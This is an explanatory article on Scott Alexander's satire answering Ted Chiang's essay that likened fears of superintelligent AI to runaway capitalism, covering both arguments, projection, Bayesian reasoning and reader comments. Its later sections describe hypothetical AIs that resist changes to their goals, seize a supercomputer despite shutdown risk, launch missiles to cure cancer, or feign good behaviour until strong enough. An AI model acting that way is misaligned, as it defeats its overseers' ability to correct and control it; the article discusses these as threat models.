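# Scott Alexander's satire "Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers"

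## The post and the essay it answers

*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* is a satire that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 15 January 2018. It answers an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued four weeks earlier that technology billionaires who say they fear superintelligent AI are unconsciously picturing their own way of doing business.

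The title mocks a slogan that several writers had arrived at by then, roughly "the real superintelligent AI is corporations". Chiang's essay first ran under a similar headline, "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism". Alexander quotes that headline, and the blogger Paul Robert Lloyd also remembers it as the original. Alexander's title replaces corporations with the literal answer, very smart computers. In the body of the post, he applies Chiang's way of reasoning to black holes, nuclear chain reactions, DNA and global warming, where it produces nonsense. He says little there about what computers will do.

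### Three terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave an early version of this definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listing scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which it would excel. He left open what it would run on, giving a single computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities. He excluded corporations, rejecting the comparison that Chiang would draw fourteen years later. The definition has hardly changed since. Writing in Asia Times, a signatory of an October 2025 statement against superintelligence research described the AI companies' goal as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

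The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI that, without malice, pursues one trivial goal so effectively that it destroys everything else. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals and end up with a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the whole Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

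An optimization process is anything that steadily pushes the world towards some measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Alexander credits alongside Bostrom with the original theory of AI risk, explains the idea in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* with the example of a car. Putting a car's parts together at random would almost certainly not produce something that can travel, because very few of the possible arrangements work. An optimization process is powerful if it can hit such small targets. Natural selection finds designs that replicate efficiently, and human intelligence finds ones that satisfy a messier set of preferences. Yudkowsky calls the description an approximation, since neither evolution nor people have fully consistent goals. Alexander's own examples are evolution, which optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism, which optimizes for money, and politics, which optimizes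 for electability. He uses the term to grant that a firm and a superintelligence have something real in common before he objects to how Chiang uses the similarity.

### Chiang's essay

BuzzFeed News published Chiang's essay on 18 December 2017, after asking a group of writers to consider the forces that shaped people's lives that year. Chiang wrote the story on which the film *Arrival* is based, and Alexander warmly recommends his fiction before criticizing the essay. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with a warning from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who told the National Governors Association that summer that AI threatened the existence of human civilization. Chiang grants that Musk is not necessarily thinking of a malicious computer like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Musk's example, from an interview in Vanity Fair, is an AI whose job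 is to pick strawberries. It redesigns itself to do the job better, and eventually it may decide that the best way to maximize its output is to destroy civilization and cover the Earth's surface with strawberry fields. The example is a version of the paperclip maximizer, in which human extinction is a side effect of the AI's goal.

Chiang writes that most people find the story absurd, and he asks why a surprising number of technologists take it seriously. Perhaps, he suggests, it is because they already know entities that operate this way, namely Silicon Valley companies. The strawberry picker grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it holds an absolute monopoly, which is what every startup wishes it could do. He thinks superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could "with equal justification" imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on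 theorems too abstract for humans to understand. He therefore attributes the focus on ruthless expansion to Silicon Valley rather than to the idea of superintelligence. The phrase "equal justification" is important because it is about as close as he comes to an argument about the machines themselves.

The rest of Chiang's essay depends on the idea of insight. Psychologists use the word for a person's recognition of their own condition, such as a patient's awareness of their mental illness. Chiang widens it to the ability to recognize patterns in one's own behaviour and question them. He believes that showing insight would be the best test of human-level cognition in an AI, and the strawberry picker would fail it. He used to find it odd that these imagined AIs could solve problems beyond any human yet never stepped back to ask whether their present course was a good idea, as nearly every adult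 has done. Then he realized that we are already surrounded by machines without insight, and "we just call them corporations". He acknowledges that people run corporations and presumably have insight, but answers that capitalism does not reward them for using it and erodes the capacity by requiring them to let the market decide what "good" means.

Chiang also compares technology companies to the AIs in doomsday stories because both are free of outside control. An entity that cannot check itself needs oversight, which society expects governments to provide through regulation, but in his view almost nobody regulates the internet. He traces this to a 1996 manifesto in which John Perry Barlow denied that governments had any jurisdiction over cyberspace. Chiang says that when people object that humans would never grant a machine so much autonomy, those who predict an AI disaster reply that the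 idea of an "off" button does not even apply. He sees in this the libertarianism, inspired by the novelist Ayn Rand, that he considers popular in Silicon Valley. As examples of the attitude in practice, he cites Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", and Uber's treatment of its drivers. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

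Some people in the field had proposed making superintelligent AI "friendly" by giving it goals that match human goals (researchers now usually call this alignment). Chiang called this ironic, given that society had done nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good. He guessed that people simply found friendly AI more fun to think about than industry regulation, just as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than mitigating global warming. The AI of 2017 did not alarm him either. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind division, had become the world's best Go player within days by playing only against itself. Chiang replied that its techniques were useless for tasks in the physical world, and that a robot that could walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs was still a long way off. He worried far more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

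Chiang also considers whether the warnings are a trick. A monster on the horizon would distract the public from companies that, as he puts it, sell their users' data to advertisers. But in that case Mark Zuckerberg should be issuing the loudest warnings, and he was fairly complacent about AI. So Chiang concludes that the doomsayers' fears are "probably genuine", but he denies that this makes the threat real. He says the fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. In his view, Bill Gates and Musk assume that a superintelligence will stop at nothing because they took that attitude themselves. Chiang then cites a saying that the critic Fredric Jameson popularized, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. He argues that Silicon Valley has imagined the world ending through capitalism in disguise: "They have unconsciously created a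 devil in their own image". In a 2021 interview quoted on downes.ca, he said more generally that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

Chiang ends the essay by arguing that corporations are the machines that need to wake up. They should recognize the consequences of their behaviour, just as a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that a planet of strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. He wants firms to rethink how they practise capitalism, though not necessarily to abandon it completely, and to behave better than the AIs they fear.

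Most of Chiang's essay is a complaint about companies. It dismisses AI risk in a few sentences, and Alexander disputes those sentences and the reasoning behind them. Early readers had already restated the essay's claims more strongly. On the day it appeared, the website Boing Boing (2017) ran a headline that described Musk's fear of AI as "a projection of his repressed terror of runaway corporations". Projection, in psychology, means unconsciously attributing one's own traits to others. Chiang never uses the word, as Alexander points out before using it himself, but it fairly describes Chiang's idea of a devil that people unconsciously make in their own image. Two days later, Salon wrote in *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) that the catastrophe Musk foretold had already arrived in the form of capitalism, which is a somewhat stronger claim than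 any Chiang had made.

### The corporate analogy before and around Chiang

Before Chiang, people were already claiming that corporations, or capitalism as a whole, are superintelligent AIs with goals that differ from ours, though the first versions of this claim did not always involve computers. In a 2010 post that the blog ayjay excerpts, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as hive organisms that pursue growth and profitability and avoid pain, meaning lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price. At the time, he compared them to alien invaders. Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) quoted the post alongside a counterpoint from the economist Paul Krugman, who blamed the financial crisis on greedy individuals who had exploited the corporate form.

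The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that large corporations meet a standard textbook's definition of an intelligent agent, which is something that perceives its environment and acts on it. His reasons were that they have goals, make plans and use resources to carry them out. He also said he believed the risk of a robot takeover was "very small", but he did not try to derive this from his comparison of corporations to intelligent agents.

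In Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013), Tim Maly responded to a scenario in which humans reward an AI by pressing a button, and the AI kills everyone and sets up a machine to press the button faster. He wrote that "we already have one of those". He suggested that pursuing profit had long been close to improving people's lives, but not the same, and that the difference had begun to show. Maly admitted that he had put these thoughts together hastily to contrast the danger people fear with the one they face.

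Chiang's psychological claim also has a forerunner in Cory Doctorow's *Skynet Ascendant* (2015). Doctorow, a novelist, thought the fear of AI was far out of proportion to what AI systems could do, and asked what present-day anxiety it expressed. "I think it's corporations," he answered. He was explaining why films like *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* still gripped the public, so his explanation applied to almost everybody. Chiang narrowed it to the people who run the companies, which made the argument more pointed but also made it depend on who was actually worried about AI.

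About nine days after Chiang's essay, Stross returned to the subject in a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. This time he compared corporations to machines instead of aliens. *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), the written text of the talk, describes corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to somewhere between 1553 and 1844, when a British law let people register a company for a fee. During the talk, Stross read out an eighteenth-century legal definition of the corporation and asked the audience whether it sounded like a piece of software. He also applied the idea of the paperclip maximizer to Musk's own companies, saying that Tesla maximizes batteries, SpaceX maximizes payloads in orbit, and both need revenue to survive.

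Like Chiang, Stross dismissed the idea that machines would soon outgrow humanity. He compared it to a religion and saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was on its way. He used the corporate analogy to ask what the history of the company can tell us about AI's likely behaviour, rather than to support this scepticism. Part of his answer was that laws, which already struggle to restrain corporations that lobby and bribe, would do even worse against "true AIs" that change too fast for legislators and courts to keep up. Stross thus treated the likeness between firms and AIs as evidence about what AI will do, while Chiang used it to explain why people are afraid and offered that explanation in place of evidence about AI.

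Writing on Boing Boing on 29 December 2017, Doctorow endorsed Stross's talk and grouped Stross with "Ted Chiang and me". He summed up what he took to be their shared view as the claim that captains of industry project their fears of their own businesses onto computers. Stross had come near this when he called Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror-blind", but only in an aside in a talk about something else. Alexander's post names only Chiang. When a commenter accused Stross of the same half-baked simile, another replied that Stross had not called fears of AI absurd or accused anyone of projection.

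## How the satire argues, step by step

Alexander divides the post into three numbered parts. He first accepts that firms resemble the AIs people fear but denies that this makes the fear absurd. He then attacks Chiang's diagnosis of the fear as projection, and finally argues that Chiang has diagnosed the wrong people.

### Part I: what the likeness proves

Alexander agrees that superintelligent AIs, as people imagine them, resemble modern capitalism, since both are optimization processes. He says humans are also optimizers of a sort, but such unusual ones that anyone used to them will naturally group all other optimizers together. Companies and future AIs both fall into that group, so he expects them to be alike in some ways, but not in enough ways to take the comparison far safely.

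Alexander writes that Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, because it consists of human beings who know that, but it has no incentive to act on it. He thinks a superintelligence will probably also know what people value and have no incentive to act on it.

This bears on insight, which Chiang says the strawberry-picking AI lacks. He grants that the people who run corporations have it, so he already accepts that an organization full of thoughtful people can carry on despite that insight. It is hard to see why he expects insight to stop a machine whose only goal is picking strawberries, since predicting that people would hate the result would give it no reason to stop. Alexander doesn't develop the point further, but links to a longer FAQ he had written on superintelligence. The Facebook example is the closest he comes in the post to arguing about whether the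 claim is true rather than about the people who believe it.

Alexander objects to how Chiang uses the comparison, which he reads as an attempt to prove that fears of AI are absurd. People borrow metaphors from science all the time. They call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, say that the rise of ISIS will start a chain reaction, or claim that social responsibility is in a company's DNA. But astronomers were unsure for a long time whether black holes existed, and none of them thought that "the REAL black hole is the Pentagon budget!" belonged in that debate.

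Alexander considers Chiang's case worse than the Pentagon one because firms and AIs share a mechanism. A budget and a black hole have little in common except that things seem to vanish into them, so the budget isn't evidence for or against black holes. Stars, however, do run on fusion. Alexander imagines someone who notices how closely a proposed fusion power plant resembles a star, declares that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concludes that there will never be fusion power in the future. Stars should instead make this person think fusion power is more plausible, since they show that fusion can release energy on a huge scale. Likewise, if companies already pursue a narrow goal at the expense of what people want, even with people running them, that is some reason to take more seriously the idea that a machine could do the same.

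The likeness between companies and a superintelligence is a reason to believe in the danger, but only a modest one. A star holds its fuel together by its own gravity, which no power plant can do, so the existence of stars doesn't settle whether engineers will ever get a fusion plant to work. Similarly, the existence of companies doesn't settle whether anyone will build a superintelligence, or what it would want.

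### Part II: projection, and how to find it anywhere

Chiang could reply that he was explaining the fear of superintelligent AI, not inferring anything about machines from companies. Alexander turns to that explanation next, quoting Chiang's passage about the devil and treating it as a claim that the fear is projection.

The usual examples of projection involve one person and one feeling. In *On Defense Mechanisms*, a LessWrong forum post that draws on a psychology textbook, a man called Dennis dislikes his boss but tells others that he likes the boss and the boss dislikes him. Such a diagnosis can be right, but Alexander, a practising psychiatrist, worries that it is far too easy to make. He says he is very reluctant to assume that a patient is projecting unless he knows them very well. He describes a patient who says she thinks her husband hates their children. A would-be therapist suggests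 that she unconsciously hates the children herself and finds it more comfortable to imagine the hatred in him, but the husband turns out to be abusing the children.

The woman's words fit either reading. We can only tell which is correct by looking at the husband, and the clever interpretation draws attention away from him. Alexander had mocked the same habit in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of the novel *Mount Misery*, set in a psychiatric hospital. One of its doctors, Malik, gets a reputation for being superficial because he assumes a patient who complains of the cold means the temperature, and he talks to patients who have lost their jobs about how to support themselves.

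Chiang was diagnosing a whole region of California with much less evidence than a therapist has. He inferred the unconscious attitudes of Musk and Gates from their business careers. Psychologists can test such claims more carefully. A comment under *On Defense Mechanisms* describes a 2012 study by Weinstein and colleagues, who measured people's sexual orientation both by asking them and with a reaction-time task. People whose two results differed reported more homophobia, which the researchers interpreted partly as a defence against a threatening truth about themselves. The commenter adds that this does not make everyone who opposes something secretly drawn to it. Still, the researchers measured the hidden trait separately from the opinion it was supposed to explain. Chiang has no such measure, and his main evidence that technologists are projecting is that the thing they fear resembles them.

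Alexander calls this search for resemblances "a known bug in the human brain". He says one can do it with anything, and it will always produce a plausible-sounding argument. He then does it with three well-established pieces of science.

Alexander begins with a mock explanation of black holes. Superstar physicists like Einstein help university science departments suck up resources that should go to the arts and humanities. Einstein therefore pictured the heavens as containing super-stars that swallow whatever is near them.

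Alexander jokes that physicists based the idea of nuclear chain reactions on their own history. Enrico Fermi discovered some things about atoms, Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about their military uses, Roosevelt set up a project, and soon two Japanese cities lay in ruins and the world was on the brink of annihilation. Having lived through this, the joke goes, physicists expected subatomic particles to behave the same way, starting with innocent little collisions and ending up responsible for a nuclear explosion. The story works even though Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, six years before the letter to Roosevelt.

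In the third parody, James Watson and Francis Crick imagined two molecules intertwining because they themselves worked closely together on the structure of DNA. DNA is full of letters that give rise to an entire body, just as their papers inspired an entire body of knowledge. Epigenetics is the study of changes in how genes work that leave the letters alone. It is relevant but usually left out for simplicity, so in the parody it stands for Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work on DNA was long neglected in the popular story.

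Black holes, chain reactions and the double helix are all real, yet Alexander explains each of them away in a few lines. He could do the same for something that doesn't exist. Like a medical test that comes back positive for every patient, a method that produces a plausible story about true and false beliefs alike is no use for identifying the false ones.

Alexander had described this style of rebuttal in his Slate Star Codex post *Proving Too Much* (2013). It challenges an argument by showing that the argument would also prove things that are obviously wrong. In the post's example, someone says that you cannot be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God, and the answer is that nobody can disprove Bigfoot either. Applied to Chiang, the rebuttal targets the rule that if an idea resembles the lives of the people who hold it, it reflects only them and nothing in the world.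 By that rule there would be no black holes, but black holes exist, so the rule is wrong. This leaves open whether AI is dangerous, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

A fair objection to the satire is that Chiang's resemblance is much closer than Alexander's puns. A firm that crushes its competitors has more in common with the strawberry picker than a physics department has with a collapsed star. A close resemblance might be decent evidence about where technologists got their picture of AI, but it isn't evidence that the picture is wrong. By the reasoning in Alexander's first part, a likeness that rests on a shared mechanism makes the picture more credible.

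Alexander ends the second part with a joke about kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. In his novel *Unsong*, the world runs on hidden correspondences between unlike things, and finding them is the best way to gain knowledge. He notes that Chiang also wrote a story about a world that runs on kabbalah, and adds that "nothing is ever a coincidence".

### Part III: who worried first

Even as kabbalah, Alexander continues, Chiang's comparison is poor, because the details do not match. It assumes that worry about AI comes from Silicon Valley. Alexander says that the original theory came from Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, "who at the time I think was living in Chicago". Leading AI scientists around the world brought it to public notice, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. (Hawking earns a parody of his own.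 Alexander credits him with discovering that information could escape from supposedly inert black holes, and finds this suspiciously like a paralysed man communicating through a speaking device. The joke bends the physics: Hawking's discovery was that black holes should give off radiation, and until 2004 he argued that they destroy information.)

Alexander was right to hedge about Chicago. In *Re*, a mailing-list message dated 25 June, Yudkowsky (2000) gave Chicago as his previous home and joked about his new one, Atlanta. A month later he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's account, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky concluded only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the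 institute then turned most of its research to that problem. So his worry probably dates from Atlanta. The mistake doesn't affect Alexander's argument, because neither city is in California.

The institute's funding complicates things further. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, began matching donations up to a total of $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisors in February 2006, and he and his foundation remained important funders until 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped match another $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. Brian Atkins, who had helped fund the institute from the start, was an internet entrepreneur but not a Silicon Valley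 tycoon.

Alexander's order of events therefore needs correcting. Chalmers published his philosophical analysis of the subject in 2010, four years before Musk's public warnings began but about four years after Thiel started funding the institute's work. Academic interest was growing in the meantime. Timelines notes that the third edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in December 2009. But much of the idea's early development happened in the Bay Area, funded partly by technology money.

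The idea goes back much further. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we must be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. The idea also appeared in fiction. Under the Slate Star Codex post, the commenter Andrew Cady objected that *The Terminator* came out when Bostrom was a child. Other readers suggested Fredric Brown's 1954 short story "Answer" and the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which dates back to the ancient writer Lucian. One of them compared the apprentice's broom to a paperclip maximizer because it pursues a simple goal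 without limit, and Cady replied that the broom's power does not come from intelligence.

This history suggests Alexander is too generous in crediting Bostrom and Yudkowsky with the original theory, but it strengthens his main point, because startup culture cannot explain why Turing or Wiener worried. Chiang, however, asked a narrower question: why do a surprising number of technologists take the scenario seriously now? People can adopt an old idea because it fits their experience, and Silicon Valley may have done so, even though the worry as a whole is not a product of Silicon Valley. Alexander's objection also doesn't refute Doctorow's broader version, in which the general public fears corporations in disguise, because that version doesn't depend on where the worriers live.

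Alexander thinks Chiang's argument becomes hopelessly weak once Silicon Valley is only one of several groups of believers, and he illustrates this with Hollywood. Many celebrities speak out about global warming, and by January 2018 the public was learning about sexual harassment in the film industry. Alexander asks whether someone may now write "The Real Problem Isn't Global Warming, It's Hollywood Harassment". The writer would feel that carbon dioxide should not be able to warm the climate, and would dismiss claims that it does as celebrities projecting their moral failings. Alexander even supplies a kabbalistic link between the two, since celebrities emit carbon dioxide when they speak and create a stifling climate for women in the industry.

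Alexander challenges readers to find any difference between this Hollywood argument and Chiang's. In both, the writer takes a dispute about a global risk, ignores the science, picks out a part of California that seems unusually concerned, points to bad behaviour there, connects it to the risk, and concludes that the worried people are peddling science fiction. Alexander adds that Chiang would of course think so, since he writes science fiction himself ("More projection!"). If the Hollywood version sounds sillier, he says, that is only because we are already convinced about global warming, which gives it "the same kind of legitimacy as self-service gas stations".

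The gas stations come from Slate Star Codex's *Self-Serving Bias* (2018), published four days earlier. Oregon had just relaxed its ban on self-service in some rural counties, and a few residents protested online that pumping one's own petrol was dangerous and a job for qualified people, though most of the world does it routinely. Alexander concluded that our sense of the absurd depends largely on what we are used to and can differ even across a state border. He included himself, admitting that he had never looked into whether Oregon's ban was wrong. By the same reasoning, Chiang's remark that the strawberry scenario "sounds absurd to most people" may largely reflect what most people were used to in 2018.

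The two cases differ in evidence as well as familiarity. People who accept global warming can point to temperature records and the measured effect of carbon dioxide on heat, which no discovery about Hollywood could change. In 2018 nobody could measure a superintelligence, so a reader without time for the technical arguments had to rely on the judgement of people who had studied them, and what shaped that judgement matters more as a result.

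### What a story about motives can do

Calling a belief false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis mocked a common form of it, which he called "Bulverism", in which someone assumes an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. Chiang comes close to doing this. He is right that a genuine fear need not reflect a real threat, since sincere people are often mistaken. But he then claims that the fear reflects the technologists' own immoderation instead, as if a fear could not have a psychological cause and also be correct.

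Where a belief came from can still matter if the belief is itself our evidence. A thermometer stuck at 30 degrees shows 30 whatever the weather. Once we learn that it is stuck, we should stop relying on it, but the temperature could still be 30.

To use invented numbers, suppose that before hearing what experts think, you give a certain risk a 10% chance of being real. Suppose also that experts fear 60% of real risks and 20% of unreal ones. Out of 100 such risks, 10 are real, and experts fear 6 of them. They also fear 18 of the 90 unreal ones. That makes 24 feared risks, of which 6 are real, so learning that experts fear this risk raises its chance of being real from 10% to 25%.

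Now suppose that projection fully explains the fear, so that experts would be afraid 60% of the time whether or not the risk was real. They would then fear 6 of the 10 real risks and 54 of the 90 unreal ones. Only 6 of the 60 feared risks would be real, which is the same 10% chance you started with. The diagnosis has cancelled the 15 points that the experts' fear had added. The chance would fall below 10% only if experts were less likely to fear a real risk than an unreal one, and nothing about projection suggests that they are.

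If projection explains only part of the experts' fear, the fear still counts as some evidence. For example, if experts are one and a half times as likely to be afraid when the risk is real as when it isn't, the chance comes out at about 14%. If projection affects the experts in Silicon Valley but not those in Oxford, the Oxford experts' fear keeps its full weight, which is why it matters to the argument that the worry did not start with the tycoons. Projection also doesn't change the original 10%, which reflects everything else you know, including any direct arguments about how such machines would behave. Chiang would need to argue about the machines themselves to lower that number.

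## Whether it answers Chiang, and how it has been used since

Alexander's post drew 362 comments on Slate Star Codex, several of them from readers who thought he had misjudged Chiang.

### What Chiang was writing about

The user komponisto wrote that Chiang's argument "is really about capitalism, not AI". On this reading, Chiang argues that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. Komponisto added that this could show AI is safe only if one assumes capitalism is safe too, which is the opposite of Chiang's point. Another reader, danielsodash, agreed, described Chiang's view of AI as neutral or perhaps complacent, and suggested worrying about both capitalism and AI.

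Komponisto is right about the essay's main subject. A piece that Salon republished from AlterNet presented Chiang as asking what happens if predatory capitalism finally destroys life on Earth. But Chiang is not "neutral" about AI. He attributes the fears to technologists' own lack of moderation rather than to "a real threat", and he tells readers that "we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division". A sympathetic blogger read him the same way, summarizing the essay in a 2017 kottke.org post as saying that we should worry less about machines becoming superintelligent and more about the ones we have already built.

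Alexander overstates things in the other direction when he says that Chiang uses the analogy to prove that fears of AI are absurd. The commenter Mellow Irony said more accurately that Chiang presupposes they are absurd and conveys this through words like "doomsayers" and "fearmongering". Mellow Irony also thought this hurt Chiang's own case, because if thinking about unfriendly AI is frivolous, and capitalism is like unfriendly AI, then perhaps worrying about capitalism is a waste of time too.

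The economist Joshua Gans had noticed the same tension a month earlier, the day after Chiang's essay appeared. In *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (Digitopoly, 2017), Gans considered Chiang's claim that the fear of AI is absurd and that technologists got it from their own experience of corporate power. He reasoned that Chiang should then argue that corporate power is less real than technologists suppose, so that their inference from companies to AI fails. Instead, Chiang spends the rest of the essay arguing that the power is all too real. "Does he think AI is a problem or not?" Gans asked, and concluded that readers never find out.

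Gans also disputed the economics. He accepted that Google, Facebook and Amazon have power, but thought they do meet the traditional criteria for monopolies in some markets and that antitrust scrutiny restrains them. Chiang had treated the lack of an ad-free, paid Facebook as a sign of what the company really wants. Gans's explanation was that few users would pay more than Facebook earns by showing them ads.

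Another commenter, yodelyak, offered a version of Chiang's argument that doesn't assume AI is harmless. In this version, the most likely builders of a dangerous AI are companies that put money first, so making companies less single-minded is part of the solution to AI risk. The user vV_Vv found a similar argument only partly convincing, because rival governments could build such an AI in a secret arms race. Still, most of the satire doesn't apply to yodelyak's version, since it gives a reason to care about capitalism *because* AI might be dangerous. Chiang doesn't make this argument, and it would be hard to reconcile with his advice not to worry about DeepMind.

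### Whether the parodies are fair

A reader called Not A Random Name thought the post looked like a series of straw men. In each of its three parts, Alexander describes a silly argument and then says that Chiang's is equivalent. The commenter called this a red flag rather than proof of a mistake, because it is easy to do the same to correct arguments. Alexander makes nearly the same complaint about Chiang, whose method of looking for resemblances also works on things that are true.

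The user carvenvisage replied that Alexander was dissecting the structure of an argument, so readers only need Chiang's essay to check whether he got it right. That seems to me the right way to judge whether any parody is fair, and by that standard some of these parodies are fairer than others.

The Hollywood example has the same structure as Chiang's reasoning, in which the misconduct of some believers explains away the belief. The fusion example differs because its imaginary speaker concludes that there will never be fusion power, whereas Chiang never says that companies' resemblance to a superintelligence rules one out.

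The Hollywood example is also an imperfect comparison. Its imaginary author rejects global warming based only on a feeling about carbon dioxide, and Alexander says Chiang likewise ignores the science. That is nearly true, but Chiang does give a few reasons of his own for doubting the danger of superintelligent AI.

### Knowing what people want

Sniffnoy, who was on Alexander's side, opened the thread by observing that Alexander hadn't answered Chiang "on the object level", meaning on whether AI is dangerous. Alexander replied, "If Chiang gets around to making an object level argument, I'll answer it". Sniffnoy then pointed to one, Chiang's claim that superintelligence is so poorly defined that we could imagine it in almost any form. Another commenter, Not A Random Name, was grateful for the exchange and noted that refuting Chiang's reasoning doesn't show that his conclusion is wrong.

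Alexander's reply also linked to section 4.1 of his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which he loosely adapted from a book by Bostrom. The section deals with the objection that a superintelligence would be too smart to make silly mistakes about what we meant, which is much like Chiang's point about insight.

Alexander imagines an AI whose goal is to cure cancer and which judges plans only by how much cancer remains, how quickly it goes and how likely the plan is to work. Launching every nuclear missile scores well on all three. The AI could work out that people would hate this plan, but its goal doesn't include what people would like, so knowing this gives it no reason to stop.

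His analogy is contraception. Humans evolved a sex drive because sex led to reproduction. People understand this and use condoms anyway, because they inherited the drive and not evolution's "purpose". So a mind can understand what it was selected for without caring about it.

The analogy shows that a mind can understand a goal without caring about it, but not that this will happen in an AI. Developers can test a model and retrain it, and evolution had no equivalent process. Alexander anticipates this objection later in the FAQ, arguing that a weak AI with bad goals might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Some of the FAQ is also dated, because he pictures programmers writing down a goal that the machine follows to the letter, whereas developers now train language models that usually understand what a request means. This makes a machine that follows its instructions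 too literally less plausible, but a model that understands what we want still might not do it.

The underlying principle is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. One commenter in the thread, mtraven, called it a particularly weak argument but did not say why.

### Chiang's reasons for doubting the danger

Chiang's most concrete reason not to worry about AI was that AlphaGo Zero's techniques didn't carry over to physical tasks such as scrambling eggs. He may have been right about those techniques, but one program's narrowness is now a much weaker reason not to worry about AI in general. According to an editor's note in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, GPT-4, a 2023 language model, could write computer programs and poetry, play chess, and outscore 89% of people on the American bar exam.

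The inference was doubtful even in 2017, because an AI doesn't need hands to do damage. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote Chiang's remark about eggs and reply that many purely mental tasks have large effects on the physical world. For example, an AI with internet access could hire people.

Chiang's claim that superintelligence is poorly defined holds up better, since the usual definition doesn't specify a superintelligence's goals. His benevolent genie and theorem-proving mathematician fit that definition as well as the strawberry picker does. The commenter petealexharris replied that this argument is self-defeating, because if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be odd to assume that most were safe. Another commenter, Peter, noted that one harmless AI mathematician wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI.

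Even the mathematician may not be harmless. Alexander's FAQ has a similar example, an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible in a year. With its own computer it can calculate one trillion. It could instead spend a month trying to seize a supercomputer 200 times faster, which would leave eleven months to calculate about 183 trillion digits. If its owners would switch it off after a failed attempt, leaving it with no digits, the attempt is still worthwhile by that goal when the chance of success is better than 1 in 183, or about 0.55%.

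This follows only if the AI wants as many digits as possible and cares about nothing else. An AI asked for the first hundred digits would have little reason to seize anything. Some sceptics deny that a superintelligence would have goals of this kind at all. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that developers already build AI systems to have goals and have little reason to stop. So the disagreement is about what sort of goals developers will end up creating, and the vagueness of the word "superintelligence" doesn't settle it.

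Skill at mathematics would reveal little about those goals. A machine might prove hard theorems because proving them was its goal, or because the results helped it get strawberries.

Chiang's remaining objection is that it would be odd for such a capable machine to lack insight. The commenter Evan Þ replied with Chiang's own examples. Chiang says that Gates and Musk stopped at nothing to reach their goals, and that some people don't notice such behaviour in themselves until a therapist or friend points it out. If very capable humans can lack insight, it is unclear why a superintelligence couldn't.

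Another problem is that Chiang makes insight a test of human-level cognition, but a machine could fail that test and still be good enough at planning to cover the Earth with strawberries. When he says the machine "ought to realize" that this isn't in its own interest, he assumes it has interests besides strawberries. Yampolskiy (2021), in an earlier survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists a similar objection, that an AI as capable as people fear wouldn't make dumb mistakes. He gives the same answer as Alexander, that an AI can be very good at reaching its goals without sharing ours.

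A superintelligence might still come to question its own goals, as Chiang expects, but the only reason he gives is that nearly every adult has done so.

### Later uses of the satire and the essay

Two days after Alexander's post appeared, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recommended it in a blog post, *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). He praised Chiang's fiction, called Alexander's post "a masterful exposition of the errors in Chiang's arguments", and said he had nothing to add. He had already spotted mostly the same errors himself. His summary of Chiang differs slightly from Alexander's. He takes Chiang to argue that capitalism is the only real danger, because it exists and superintelligent AI doesn't, and he calls that conclusion a non sequitur.

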